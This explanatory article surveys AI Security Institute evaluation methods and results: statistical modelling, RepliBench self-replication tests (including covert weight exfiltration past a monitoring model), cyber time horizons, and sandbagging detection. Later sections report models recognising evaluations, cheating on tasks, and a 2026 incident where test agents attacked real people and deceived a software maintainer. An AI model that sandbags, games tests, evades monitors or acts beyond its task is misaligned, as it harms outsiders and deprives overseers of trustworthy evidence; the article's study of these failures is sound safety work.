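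Repeated failure also doesn't prove that an agent can't do a task. An agent with a 5% success rate will fail ten times in a row 60% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, they can be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing all four steps is at most 1%, for up to 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same conclusion holds for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in real use than in the test, which the test results can't confirm.

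Repeating the same task removes only some of the uncertainty. Five hundred runs on one hosting company's panel would give a precise success rate for that panel but little idea of how the agent would do on others.

HiBayES, a statistical method and software package from AISI, is meant for data like these. Evaluators could analyse every task separately, which wastes what similar tasks reveal, or lump all the runs together, which ignores the differences between tasks. A hierarchical Bayesian model is a compromise. In a simple version, if an agent succeeds in k of n runs on a task,

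k ~ Binomial(n, p)

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ

θ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

Here p is the true success rate on that task, and θ is that rate converted to a scale that runs from minus infinity to infinity. Each task has its own θ, and these values vary around a common average μ with a spread of σ. The software estimates the average, the spread and the individual rates together, starting from assumptions that the researcher has to state.

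Suppose the agent publishes successfully about 60% of the time with most hosting companies but fails twice with a new one, for a raw score of 0% there. As a rough approximation to the full calculation, the other companies' results can be treated as ten earlier runs, six of them successful. Adding the two failures gives an estimate of 6 out of 12, or 50%. After 50 failures, the estimate would be 6 out of 60, or 10%, because the new company's results would outweigh the earlier ones. If success rates differ greatly between companies, σ is large and the other companies' results count for less.

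Evaluators can share information between models in the same way, so that results from older models inform the estimate for a new one. This helps when data are scarce, but it could mislead evaluators about a model that is much better than its predecessors, which is the case they most need to detect.

Some evidence suggests that the method works better than simpler ones. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of calculating uncertainty. On an agent benchmark, hierarchical Bayesian estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results. An estimate that changes a lot with sample size is a poor basis for a decision, though a stable estimate can still be wrong.

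The method also gives a range of plausible success rates, which is important near a danger threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a threshold of 25% and point out that few people would call a model harmless if it scored 24.9% but risky if it scored 25.1%.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces a tool that uses such ranges to decide when to stop testing. The tool keeps testing on tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise or has stabilised. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it requires more data before stopping, because in a test for a dangerous ability one success may matter more than hundreds of failures.

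## What the tests found and how far to trust them

For its first two years, AISI showed most of its results only to governments and AI companies. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and draws on tests of more than 30 models. Cooney is not an author, but some of the results come from RepliBench, the self-replication benchmark on which he is the last author. AISI planned regular editions, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. By 25 November 2026, it had not announced a second one on its blog, so the published autonomy figures stop in 2025.

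### Software and research tasks

The autonomy tasks fall into three groups. Precursor tasks test general skills that more dangerous abilities depend on. The other two groups contain simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication.

The clearest result is for software engineering. In late 2023, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time on tasks that would take a human expert an hour or more. By mid-2025, they succeeded over 40% of the time. AISI describes these tasks as well-scoped, meaning someone has already decided what to build. Researchers spend much of their time making such decisions, so the result is better evidence about the coding part of AI research than about the rest.

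AISI doesn't name the models, because it wanted to show trends, not rank companies. This makes the figures hard to check, since an outsider can't look up how the same model did on another test or see whether one company's models account for most of the rise. AISI plots each model at its original release date, but for some models released before 2025 it tested a later version. If the later versions were better, the early scores are slightly too high for their dates, and the real rise was steeper.

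### RepliBench

RepliBench tests the component skills of self-replication separately and in simplified form. The AI Security Institute's research agenda refers to 50 tasks and the trends report refers to 20 evaluations, presumably because some evaluations contain several tasks. One checks whether a model can copy a set of weights out of a system while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing.

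The trends report covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. On these, the best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%.

That doesn't mean those models had a 60% chance of replicating. Suppose an agent always passes seven of the 11 tests and never passes the other four. Its average is 64%, but if any of the four skills is essential, it can't replicate. The actual results were uneven in a similar but less extreme way. The five best models of the third quarter of 2025 did well at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled with the later ones, getting a copy to run and keeping it running. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

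Eleven tests also give an imprecise average. AISI calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the success rates on the different tasks by the square root of the number of tasks. For the agent in the example, this is 0.50/√11, or about 15 percentage points, so a 95% range would run from roughly 34% to 93%. Chance can't plausibly explain a rise from 5% to 60%, but it could easily explain a gap of ten points between two models.

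The simulation leaves out some of what real replication would require, such as completing every stage in order without being noticed. According to AISI, even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being asked. But AISI also thinks its tests may generally understate what models can do, since it often couldn't fine-tune them and didn't always build tools to suit them. These errors have opposite effects and nobody knows how large they are, so the 60% is more useful for comparing models over time than for estimating how close any of them was to replicating.

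The benchmark measures what models are able to do, not how likely they are to do it. In its other work up to the end of 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

### How quickly task length is growing

AISI's more recent *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, tracks models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

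To get from test results to a doubling time, researchers fit two curves. The first describes a single model. In the method AISI borrowed from METR, the model's success rate p on tasks of length t follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β describes how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. For the 80% horizon, p is 0.8, so the left side becomes log 4, or about 1.39, and the horizon is h divided by 2^(1.39/β). If β is 0.7, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of about one hour.

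The second curve runs through the best models of each period. If the horizon H doubles every T months, then

log₂ H = a + m/T

where m is the number of months since some starting date and a is a constant. This is a straight line, so researchers plot log₂ H against the models' release dates, find the line that fits best, and take T as one divided by its slope. With just two models the arithmetic is simple. If the horizon goes from 10 minutes to 80 minutes in 15 months, it has doubled three times, and T is five months.

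In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over two years, a horizon would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of an even faster trend.

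The 4.7-month doubling time doesn't depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out each in turn gives estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups' results give similar rates. From METR's results on software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024. The three estimates use different tasks, which is reassuring, but Lyptus and AISI both follow METR's method and would share any flaw in it.

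The trends report's figures are now out of date, and its 40% success rate on hour-long software tasks is far below what current models can do. If METR's rate held from mid-2025 to December 2026, the tasks that models could complete became about 16 times longer in that time.

### Why other work may be different

AISI's estimates apply to tasks like those in its suite, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. Quick feedback and easy retries help an agent on such tasks, but much other work offers neither. RepliBench, for instance, includes the identity checks that financial services require. A real bank that rejects a suspicious application may not consider another from the same applicant, so an agent that improves mainly by making more attempts would gain much less there.

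There is some evidence that the trend extends beyond hacking. AISI cites METR's finding that horizons have also been growing in mathematics, competitive programming and visual computer use. But a program can check the answer in most of these fields too, so they are weak evidence about work where success is a matter of judgement, such as choosing a research project.

Even if two kinds of work have the same doubling time, models can be far better at one than the other. Suppose the horizon is eight hours for cyber tasks and 15 minutes for some other work, and both double every 4.7 months. The shorter horizon needs five doublings to reach eight hours, so it is about two years behind. Someone who knew only the doubling time could badly misjudge the present risk in either kind of work.

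### Running out of hard tasks

A test is saturated when models do so well that their scores can hardly rise. The cyber suite is close to this point. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

Saturation is a problem for the first of the two curves, which needs some failures to show where a model's success rate begins to fall. Without the token limit, the newest models fail so rarely that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. The limit keeps the trend measurable by holding the models back, but it probably makes progress look slower than it is, because recent models gain the most from extra tokens. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the suite and relied on estimates for the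 rest. Human timings are scarcest for the longest tasks, on which the newest horizon estimates depend most.

For harder tests, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent must work through in many steps. In the trends report, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages of one range but rarely the other two. By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one range in six of ten attempts and another in three of ten.

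In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on its hardest range so far, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits the joint Cyber and Autonomous Systems team and lists no individual authors.

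Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate on this range is at least 78%. That rate applies to one network under favourable conditions. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The result still matters because the model found routes that the designers hadn't put there. But since its predecessor never solved the range and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time, AISI will need a harder range to measure how much better the newer model is.

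### Sandbagging and cheating

Low scores are reassuring only if they reflect what the model can do. A model that deliberately underperforms, which is known as sandbagging, could look harmless, and its developer might then release it without proper safeguards. The AI Security Institute's research agenda describes three versions of the problem. A model might misbehave so rarely that a limited number of runs would miss it. It might behave well until it detected evidence that pre-release testing was over. Or it might recognise an evaluation and deliberately do badly.

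Recognising an evaluation may not be very hard for an AI agent. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its operators, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

Models can sandbag when told to, doing worse on dangerous tasks while doing as well as ever on harmless ones. AISI has confirmed that even open-weight models several generations old can do this subtly. To detect sandbagging, AISI tried monitors, which read a model's answers and chain of thought, and probes, which are small classifiers that look for signs of deception in the model's activations. On small models, the probes worked on both easy and hard tasks, while the monitors got worse as the tasks got harder. On a larger model that was using tools, both became less accurate. One possible reason is that models make more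 genuine mistakes on hard tasks, and these can look just like deliberate ones.

False alarms matter a lot when sandbagging is rare. Suppose three of 2,700 test transcripts contain it, and a detector flags all three but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. Then 54 of the 57 flagged transcripts contain no sandbagging.

AISI ran a monitor on just over 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no model that wrote about intending to underperform, though in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. If the monitor were perfect and the transcripts independent, finding no sandbagging would put its rate below about 0.11% with 95% confidence. But the monitor would probably miss a model that sandbagged without writing about it, so the search is decent evidence that models weren't openly planning to fail and much weaker evidence that none of them held back.

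Sandbagging lowers scores, so it is a poor explanation for their rise. It mainly casts doubt on findings that a model can't do something. Cheating makes evidence that a model can do something less reliable, because an agent that finds the answer in a stray file gets credit for a skill it hasn't shown. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to examine successes as well as failures.

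### The 2026 testing incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents working on a hacking challenge had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations over the previous few days. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and its investigation found no resulting harm. AISI doesn't name the staff who ran the test, and nothing in its account connects Cooney to the test.

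Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages aren't reliable estimates of how likely each model is to misbehave, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used, so a single agent's persistence may account for several of Mythos 5's nine runs.

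The conditions were unusual as well. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it appear to the agent that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. This explains only part of the behaviour, since some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI also couldn't establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

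The agents weren't replicating or sandbagging, so the incident doesn't contradict what the trends report found about those two behaviours. But they used deception without being told to, which RepliBench would have been unlikely to reveal because it tests ability. The problem doesn't seem to be going away with newer models. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

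AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work, having made three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. First, it tightened control of internet access, which staff now have to justify for each evaluation. Second, it added monitoring that runs during a test and can flag or block actions outside the test's scope. In July, it had relied on general security monitoring, which raised the alarm only after agents had been acting against outsiders for days. Third, it reviewed how it designs evaluations, including checks that the agent can solve each task in the intended way.

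The new controls may affect what the cyber tests measure. An attacker would have the open internet, and an agent without it may score lower even if it is just as skilled. AISI hopes to keep the tests realistic despite the restrictions, but comparisons between cyber results from before and after the change will need care. Its other evaluations already had detailed network controls, so they shouldn't have this problem.
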